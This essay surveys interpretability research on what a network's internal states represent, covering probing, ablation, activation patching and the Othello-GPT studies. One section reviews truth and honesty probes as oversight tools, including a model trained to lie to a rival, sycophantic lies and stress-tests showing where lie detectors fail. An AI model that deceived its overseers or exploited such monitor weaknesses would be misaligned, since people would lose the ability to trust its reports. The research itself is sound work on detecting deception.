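It is harder to say which task the states are for. Language models first learn to predict text and then usually go through further training with a different objective. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this can change what a model's states refer to. In their view, a state refers to something in the world only if it has the right causal and historical relations to it, and models tuned on human feedback have states like that. A model trained only to continue text does its job well when it predicts a popular falsehood that the writer did in fact go on to type. If raters mark down falsehoods,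 the same prediction becomes a mistake. A state could therefore have one function after the first stage of training and another after the second. (Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such models understand what they write.)

### Harding's criteria

None of this tells an experimenter how to test whether a particular state represents a particular property. Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), takes conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns them into tests for language models. She proposes that a layer's activations represent a property of the input, relative to a task, if they meet three criteria:

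- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property on some input.

The test for information is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the property Z from the activations h, and try it on new inputs. The information that h carries about Z is

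I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is what remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

To test whether a model uses a property Z, the experimenter changes the activations so that plausible probes become less certain about Z, while their predictions about other properties stay nearly the same. If the model uses Z, its output should then get worse in a way that losing information about Z would explain. Suppose a model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the change moves both to 50%, the model was probably using information about grammatical number. If the model instead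 gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the change has affected something, but the model still predicts a singular verb.

The test for misrepresentation starts from the model's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to a state that represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift the activations until the probes predict "noun", again leaving other properties alone, and see whether BERT now rates the sentence as more acceptable. If it doesn't, the researcher's explanation is wrong, at least for that layer.

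### Why error matters

A theory of content that leaves no room for error can't explain failures. Suppose a mental state stands for whatever causes it, and someone mistakes crumpled paper blowing down a street for a cat. Both cats and crumpled paper can cause the state, so it stands for "cat or crumpled paper", and the person was right. A researcher who describes a unit by listing everything that activates it runs into the same problem, because anything that might have counted as an error becomes another item on the list.

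*Representation in large language models* disputes the third criterion. The paper argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so wanting to explain failures is no reason to require that error be possible. It also objects that tying representation to one task makes claims about it less general. The first objection would refute a requirement that a state has actually made a mistake, but Harding only requires that a mistake be possible. Anyone who says what a state represents still has to say which cases would be mistakes. Otherwise, "noun" and "noun, except for 'waltzes'" are equally good descriptions of the same state.

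An internal state's causal role alone may not determine which description of it is correct. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses the task of saying whether two pairs of pictures are alike, meaning that both pairs match or both don't. A network might do this with one internal state for whether the first pair matches and another for the second pair. Suppose it works perfectly except that one mismatched pair produces the state that normally goes with a match, so the network gives the wrong answer. We could say that the state represents sameness and misrepresents this pair. We could also say that it represents "the same, or this particular pair" and never misrepresents anything. The second description fits the network's causal structure exactly, and the first only approximately.

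Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons to prefer "sameness" anyway. It is simpler and may predict more. Also, if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error, the network may be moving towards the right answer. These are good reasons, but they depend on facts about the network's surroundings or on what makes a good explanation.

### The frog's detector

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. If such things were nearly always flies where frogs evolved, the internal state that triggers the snap could mean "fly" or "small dark moving thing". Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which it means, because snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things.

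The usual reply is that selection favours a trait only for properties that make a causal difference. This explains why hearts are for pumping blood and not for making noise, but it doesn't settle whether the frog's response is for catching small, dark, moving things or for catching food. Frogs got fed because they responded to such things and because those things were nutritious, so both properties made a difference.

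Millikan looks at the part of the frog that uses the state. The prey-catching system helped frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue landed, so she concludes that the state means "frog food". Karen Neander looks at the part that produces the state. She argues that selection can't have favoured a frog's visual system for responding to nutrition, because it can't detect nutrition, and that the visual content is something like "small, dark, moving". Millikan would therefore say that a frog snapping at an inedible speck has made an error, while Neander would say that its visual system has worked correctly. Neander's account still allows for errors, such as when a frog with brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

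The two philosophers could agree on every fact about the frog's wiring, behaviour and ancestry and still disagree about whether a state's causes or the needs of whatever uses it should determine its content. Neander favours the causes, partly because that choice suits the science of vision, in which explanations begin with visible surfaces. The same choice comes up for a hidden layer, because earlier layers produce its states and later layers use them.

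### Wolves in the snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a simple classifier with a similar ambiguity. It computed a weighted score from the early activations of an existing image network. The experimenters trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

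In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see if people would notice. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each image had influenced the prediction, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the background. The explanations showed what influenced the predictions, but the students could tell that relying on the background was a fault because they already knew the task was to recognise wolves.

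A small calculation shows how little such training data settles. Let *a* be 1 for a wolf and 0 for a husky, and let *s* be 1 if there is snow and 0 if there isn't. A unit computes

h = w₁a + w₂s

and answers "wolf" when h is above 0.5. Training pushes h towards 1 for wolves and 0 for huskies. Because *a* and *s* are equal in every training photograph, both weights always receive the same correction, so their sum changes but their difference doesn't. If they start at 0.1 and 0.7, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. If they start at 0.7 and 0.1, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. Both networks then have a loss of zero. For a husky in snow, however, the network that relies mostly on snow computes 0.8 and answers "wolf", while the one that relies mostly on the animal computes 0.2 and answers "husky".

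Reading a unit's weights or testing it on a photograph can show which cue it relies on, but may not settle what the unit represents. Suppose two teams train the same network on the same photographs, both starting from weights of 0.1 and 0.7. The first team wants a wolf detector and the second wants a snow detector. Each photograph has the same numerical label for both teams, but 1 means "wolf" to the first team and "snow" to the second. All the corrections during training are therefore the same, and the finished networks are identical. If both compute 0.8 for a husky in snow, only the wolf detector has made a mistake. The unit's full causal role and the numerical record of its training are the same in both cases, which differ only in what the teams wanted the output for.

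Many philosophers would not let the teams' intentions settle the matter, because they want to explain how content could arise in nature without someone already having thoughts about wolves. A researcher studying an engineered network can be less strict, but the teams' intentions apply most clearly to the output and much less clearly to a unit several layers back. Such a unit might detect snow accurately, while later layers wrongly use its activity as evidence of a wolf.

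Further facts can narrow the possibilities:

- Behaviour on new inputs shows which cue matters. Huskies in snow and wolves on grass separate the animal from the background, and pale sand would separate snow from any light background. The 2016 classifier's response to light backgrounds suggests that even "snow" was too generous a description.
- Downstream use shows what the rest of the network treats the state as. If later layers also use it to answer questions about the weather, "snow" makes sense of all its uses and "wolf" doesn't.

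Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary animals shows that testing what a state responds to may not settle what it represents. A mutation makes animals called kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see it. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which is the only reason the mutation spread. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in the kimu represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. This test shows that the state responds to red, which Millikan accepts, but she denies that a state must represent whatever causes it.

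Harding accepts that if two properties go together in the training data, and no experiment can change the information about one without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* explains why many philosophers resist this conclusion for animals. They may disagree about whether certain neurons represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, but they are reluctant to say that there is no fact of the matter, partly because many states in human brains might then lack a definite content too. Indeterminacy seems more acceptable for a network trained on 20 photographs, where it is accurate to report that the activations represent snow or wolf and that the training data did not separate the two.

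### A state that no longer does anything

Suppose a unit once helped a network recognise snow, but later training shifted that role to other parts of the network and left the unit's outgoing weights at zero. The unit still activates for snow, so a probe would find the information. But because the unit contributes nothing to the output, it has no function on the causal-role account and fails Harding's use criterion.

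A simple selected-effect account would imply that the unit still has its old function and is failing to perform it, like the damaged pineal gland. It would also imply that an emu's wings are defective instruments of flight. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith avoided this in the 1990s by tying function to recent selection, which no longer maintains those wings for flying. Their version suits the network too. The correction to a unit's incoming weights is multiplied by its outgoing weight, so while that is zero, training does nothing to maintain what the unit responds to. If the training procedure shrinks weights, the response fades. Otherwise it can stay unchanged, since a network has no random mutations to degrade unused parts. "Recent" has to mean late in training, though, or every state would eventually lose its function once training stopped.

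A unit that has a causal role may also appear idle in an experiment. It might matter only for inputs that nobody has tried, or another component might take over when the experimenter switches it off.

### Whether content adds anything

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that saying a unit "stands for snow" explains nothing, because the weights and the input already determine every activation and output. Frances Egan makes a related criticism of Shea's account. She argues that it leaves contents with no explanatory role, and that the theorist's own purposes help to fix the content, a pragmatic element the account does not recognise. Shea has published a reply.

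The sceptic is right that content is not an extra cause inside the network. But a description of the network's internals does not by itself explain why the network succeeds on some inputs and fails on others. The wolf detector and the snow detector have the same internal description, but only the wolf detector is wrong when it responds to a husky in snow. An explanation of why the wolf detector works on winter photographs from one region and fails on summer ones has to mention wolves, snow and how often they occur together. The sceptic can call this a wider causal description, and perhaps it is, but it explains what a claim about content was supposed to explain.

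A state's content also supports predictions about cases that nobody has recorded, whereas a list of past activations does not. Geiger and colleagues concede that a good causal map is hard to improve on for explaining one fixed behaviour of one system at one time, but people usually want to know what the system will do next. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces because some state in her brain represents sameness in general. She should then also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell them apart. If she can tell them apart but can't compare them, the state represents sameness only within some narrower range.

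Egan's point about the theorist's purposes is harder to dismiss. Harding's criteria apply only once someone has specified the task, and she acknowledges that she stipulates it. For a trained network, the loss and the training data limit the choice of task, but they don't always reduce it to one, as the two identical detectors show.

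## Reading a state without changing it

Harding's test for information uses a probe, which doesn't change the network. The experimenter runs the network as usual, saves the activations and analyzes those. Probing takes little compute, and researchers have used it to look for grammar, geography and dishonesty, but it is hard to say what a successful probe has found.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. She collects statements with known labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and runs them through the model. For each statement, she records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because attention can bring information from the whole sentence to that position. She fits a probe to most of the examples and tests it on the rest.

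The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. With two activations, weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, an input with activations 1 and 0.5 gets a total of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b by small corrections, as in ordinary training, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Larger probes add hidden layers between the activations and the answer.

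The list w is a direction in the activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fits a w with 4,096 entries at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and calls it that layer's truth direction.

Many studies score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but ranks false statements above true ones, so it has detected a difference between them, but not the one it is labeled as detecting.

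### From "decodable" to "represented"

A probe's good score on new inputs shows that a property is decodable. To conclude that the network represents the property, a researcher must also assume that training put the information there, that the probe is detecting this property rather than another that accompanies it in the examples, and that later layers use it. A probe can score well even if any of these assumptions is false.

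With enough examples, a large enough probe could learn to work out almost any property from the input text alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that the same is true of any activations that preserve the text. A probe's high score might therefore show only that the probe has learned the task.

Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to test how well a probe could do by memorising. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always count as a plural noun. Because these tags carry no grammatical information, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the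 real task minus its accuracy on the control.

A linear probe got 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer therefore raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real parts of speech and 21.6 points on the random ones. Cutting the layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with accuracy on the real parts of speech at 97.2%.

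The control also changed a comparison between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's probes may have been more accurate only because its activations make words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objected in 2020 that such control tasks don't look much like language. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe for the control just memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. That number depends on how hard the probe is to fit as well as how well it finally performs.

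### Encoded without being needed

Even a selective probe may find information that is irrelevant to the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all. Because tense never varied in those pairs, it could not help a network trained on them choose an answer.

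They then probed for tense on sentences that did vary in tense. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same type trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. The probe's accuracy could not have come from memorizing particular verbs, because none of the verbs in its test sentences appeared in its training sentences.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. Ravichander and colleagues had taken these from an earlier model trained on a large body of text. When they started from random embeddings instead, the probes' accuracy for tense fell to between 61% and 63%, still above chance. Their method of sorting sentences by tense was imperfect, so they may have included a few present-tense pairs by mistake.

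A cleaner experiment used strings of letters. Networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the experimenters inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, even though it had no bearing on the answer. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less of this information. This makes sense because training puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard irrelevant information.

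To find out whether a network uses a property, an experimenter has to remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT's final activations. They fitted a linear probe for the property and subtracted the part of each activation list that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

Multiplying out gives w·h′ = 0, so that probe now gets no information from the activations. Other directions may still predict the property, so the researchers fitted a new probe to what remained and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the step that predicts words. Removing any information might harm the predictions, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions.

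Before any removal, BERT's word prediction was about 94% accurate. The table gives percentages for four of the six properties they tested.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
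| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could easily find phrase boundaries, but removing the boundary information did no damage. Across all six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a decodable property need not matter to the next step.

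However, earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The input in these runs also included the word BERT was supposed to predict. When they hid that word, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than removing random directions did.

The networks in these experiments are now obsolete, but the controls are still in use. The survey by Barez and colleagues presents selectivity as a standard check, and in recent studies researchers design the control around the shortcut that most concerns them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could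 do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat that control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

A probe that detects only something correlated with the target property will still score higher on the real labels than on random ones, because random labels break the link to every property at once. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far in adding that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the target property.

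### Finding sentiment in a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The scanner measures many small volumes of tissue, and the analysis tested each one separately. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a thousand tests will produce about fifty. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for this.

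*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does the same to BERT. The experimenters gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing. They then ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and, at every layer, found the directions along which these averages varied most. Several of these directions correlated with sentiment at the conventional 5% level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

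Like the salmon's, these correlations are weak, and the experimenters expect a correction for the number of tests to remove them. The probe, however, probably succeeds because random weights scramble the input without destroying it. The word "terrible" gets an arbitrary list of numbers, but always the same list, so its presence shifts a sentence's average in a consistent direction. The network only makes words distinguishable, and the probe can learn from the labels that this direction goes with bad reviews.

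A better comparison than chance is therefore a set of random networks. The experimenter gives the network new random weights B times, fits a probe to each version, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one)/(B + 1)

If 30 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the trained network's score is unremarkable. If none match it, p is about 0.01.

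The paper applies this test to three earlier kinds of result, with 100 random networks each time:

- On the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT. At no layer did they score significantly better than probes on random networks, although the later layers came closer.
- On parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.
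- On the latitude and longitude of places, the experimenters used a small language model called Pythia and kept its trained word embeddings, randomising only the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and after the random layers a probe could still recover about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the end they were clearly ahead of the random ones.

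The test measures different things depending on how much of the network is random. Randomising everything shows what the probe could get from the identity of the words. To see what the trained layers above the embeddings add, researchers keep the trained embeddings and randomise only those layers.

This corrects one error, which is crediting training for information that any network with the same architecture would pass along. A failed test doesn't show that the information is missing. The paper warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is available from the words and survives in random layers. Passing the test also doesn't show that the network uses the property. A network that inherited information about tense from its word embeddings could beat a random one without needing that information. The paper calls removing such artefacts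 "a low bar" and proposes the test as part of a wider statistical framework.

### Probes for truth

Probes for truth and honesty have attracted the most interest because they might be useful for oversight. If a model's activations marked its own false statements as false, a probe could flag them as lies. But in ordinary text, truth correlates with many other properties. True statements tend to be more predictable than false ones, and models usually produce them when following instructions.

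Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that classifiers applied to a model's activations, known as probes, could distinguish true statements from false ones. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that such probes failed when the statements contained "not". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites these findings as its reason for testing probes mainly on inputs unlike their training data.

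Poulis and colleagues show how the failure with "not" arises. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect from the fourth layer of Llama 3.1 8B onwards, but on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would produce this result. It would give a high score to "Paris is in France", which is true, and to "Paris is not in France", which is false. In the middle layers, the probes began to classify both kinds of statement correctly, so the same training examples gave a misleading direction in early layers and a better one in middle layers. For arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52", truth became decodable only in later layers, and probes transferred worse to tasks that needed more steps.

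In studies of lying, truth is also easy to confuse with the answer that the situation calls for. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to separate the two. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations would be identical whether its designer meant it to detect the true bit or the prescribed answer. The unit trained on wolves in snow was ambiguous in the same way.

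Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe fitted only to conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit from the same activations with a score of 1.000, so the first probe's low score did not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

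That probe also had about twice as many training examples. Because the bit was written in the prompt, the probe may have been reading a retained copy. Still, the result shows that a low score is poor evidence that information is gone. Good validation scores weren't conclusive either. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were both perfect on new conversations with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

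### Honesty probes on new kinds of input

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes trained on contrasting honest and dishonest instructions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception absent from their training data. Other kinds of lie have been harder to detect. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer after a user claiming expertise preferred another.

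When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on every kind of data together, it did well on all of them, including sycophancy. So a general direction existed, but the earlier probes had failed to find it. This is a good reason not to treat poor transfer as proof that a model has several unrelated notions of truth. However, the general probe had to be trained on examples of sycophancy before it could detect them.

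von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put eight earlier probes through a harder test. They had three models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant says by default. (One could dispute calling role-play lying, but their reason is practical: users read the same falsehood either way.)

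On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. However, all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed an instruction to play a role, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. The experimenters therefore reran the probes with the role-play instruction before both the true and the false answers. To test whether the probes were detecting obedience, they also used a prompt that asked the model to add two numbers and put the sum in square brackets, then supplied a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

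| What the probe's training contrasted | Original prompts | Same role-play prompt | True answers disobey |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false answers, some under orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

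All but one of the earlier probes fell below 0.5 when the true answers were disobedient. The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, so true answers were no longer consistently the obedient or likelier ones. Given that training, the perfect score in the last column is expected. The 0.976 is more impressive, although there too the true answers were unlikely and disobedient, a pattern the probe had trained on.

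Other shortcuts probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the tests for obedience, likelihood and the role's private beliefs. But it scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a role-play prompt, and nobody has identified the cause.

### Prediction within a tested range

A probe on its own can show how well a score predicts a label on inputs like those tested. That is enough for some purposes, such as a lie detector, which has to go off at the right times whether or not the model uses the direction the detector reads.

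It is hard to know which inputs count as "like these". *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that truth probes on medical questions mostly kept working when the questions were worded more or less formally, but broke down on negation and even on a different set of exam questions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions used to train a deception probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. A single improved probe raised AUC (the same measure as AUROC) by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match.

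Knowing that a probe predicts well is not enough for a developer who wants to make a model more honest. Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along the truth directions they had found and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to wrong ones. Most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened this preference, but the general direction, which had predicted truth across every kind of data, slightly weakened it. The researchers suggest that such a direction may be good enough for monitoring a model even if it does not help produce truthful answers.

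## Changing a state to see what it does

A probe only reads activations, so it cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. To find out, an experimenter changes a state partway through a run, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. The experimenter can remove the state, replace it with the state from another input, or push it in a chosen direction, and these interventions support different conclusions.

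### Removing, swapping and pushing

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, most simply by setting its activations to zero. If the output then gets worse, the network depended on that component for that input. The damage doesn't show what the component was for, just as finding that Donkey Kong won't run without a certain transistor doesn't show what that transistor does. Zeros can also be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so those layers may fail because their input is strange and not because they lack information. One remedy is to replace the activations with the component's activations from unrelated inputs, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues did in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 15 other prompts each time.

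An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces a component's activations on one input with its activations on another input chosen for comparison. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter saves one component's activations from that run and inserts them while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component carried something that differs between the two prompts and that later layers use to choose a city. It might be the landmark, the country or the city, since the prompts differ in all three. Pairs of inputs that differ in fewer ways allow a narrower conclusion.

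An experimenter can also swap a single direction and leave the rest of the state alone. If h is the original state, h′ the state from the other input and v a direction of length 1, the patched state is

h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Steering adds a multiple of a direction without taking a value from another run:

h_new = h + αv

If steering changes the output as expected, later layers respond to that direction, and the experimenter can use it to control the network. This result is weaker evidence about what the network does without steering, because the experimenter chooses α and can push the state well beyond its usual range.

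### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not who holds them, since a disc can change colour many times.

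In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to continue such lists. Their main version, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. It had one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc (the other four start occupied), and nothing in its training described the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another version, trained only on games that did not open on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain its performance.

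They then trained linear probes and probes with a hidden layer to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the error rate for each type of probe at its best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes on the random network did much better, presumably because its activations preserve some information about which squares players have used. Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helped on random weights but removed most of the errors on trained ones. So the larger probe was not computing the board by itself from the list of moves.

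To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square and adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, against 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the network could not have learned the right moves for those boards from games that reached them.

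These experiments needed edits at several layers in a row, and worked best with five. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but the probe's output at the next layer was the old colour again. Later layers still had access to information from before the edit.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Because linear probes had done badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to say whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, whereas their linear probes for black and white never exceeded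 75%. (Their probes on a random network scored only 34% to 37%, worse than always guessing "empty", so Li and colleagues' figures are the better baseline.)

Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t = 1. If the activations hold m along one direction and t along another, a linear probe can read m directly. But no weighted sum of m and t is positive exactly when m × t is, so a probe for whether the disc is black needs a hidden layer to combine them.

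Nanda and colleagues could then edit the network's representation of the board by steering. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer changed a disc's owner and left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, about the same as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

Li and colleagues had therefore misdescribed what they were editing, yet their edits had worked. When Black is about to move, for example, "make this disc black" and "make this disc belong to the player about to move" are the same change, so a successful edit cannot show which description is right. Other evidence supports "mine" and "yours". The same direction works on both players' turns, and some of the network's attention heads (the separate units of an attention step) draw only on every second move, and so on only one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues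 took the misdescription as a warning about researchers projecting their own categories onto a network.

Comparing directions can mislead too, because two directions can have the same effect on later layers without pointing the same way. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers that learned several variants of Othello at once. It reports that the probe directions for ordinary Othello were only moderately similar to those for one variant, but steered that variant's board about as well as the variant's own directions did.

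### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it cannot update the board one move at a time, as a person reading a list of moves would. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a probe for "mine" and "yours" succeeded even on a version with a single layer. The network must get many squares right by some quicker method.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, suggests that the network's method is a large collection of local rules. One rule, in the first two layers, treats B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to be the opponent's if someone has played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when B4 is really "mine", and later layers then take longer to reach the right answer.

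The researchers also found 610 neurons that detected patterns making a particular move legal almost perfectly across 60,000 board positions. Ablating such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly affected the other moves. This is a noticeable drop, since a network that spreads its prediction over ten legal moves gives each about 10%. Ablating them in the last layer raised the probability by 15 points. Those neurons detect that a move is legal but lower its probability, perhaps because the network has to divide its prediction evenly among the legal moves. A researcher who knew only what activated them would probably have guessed their effect wrongly.

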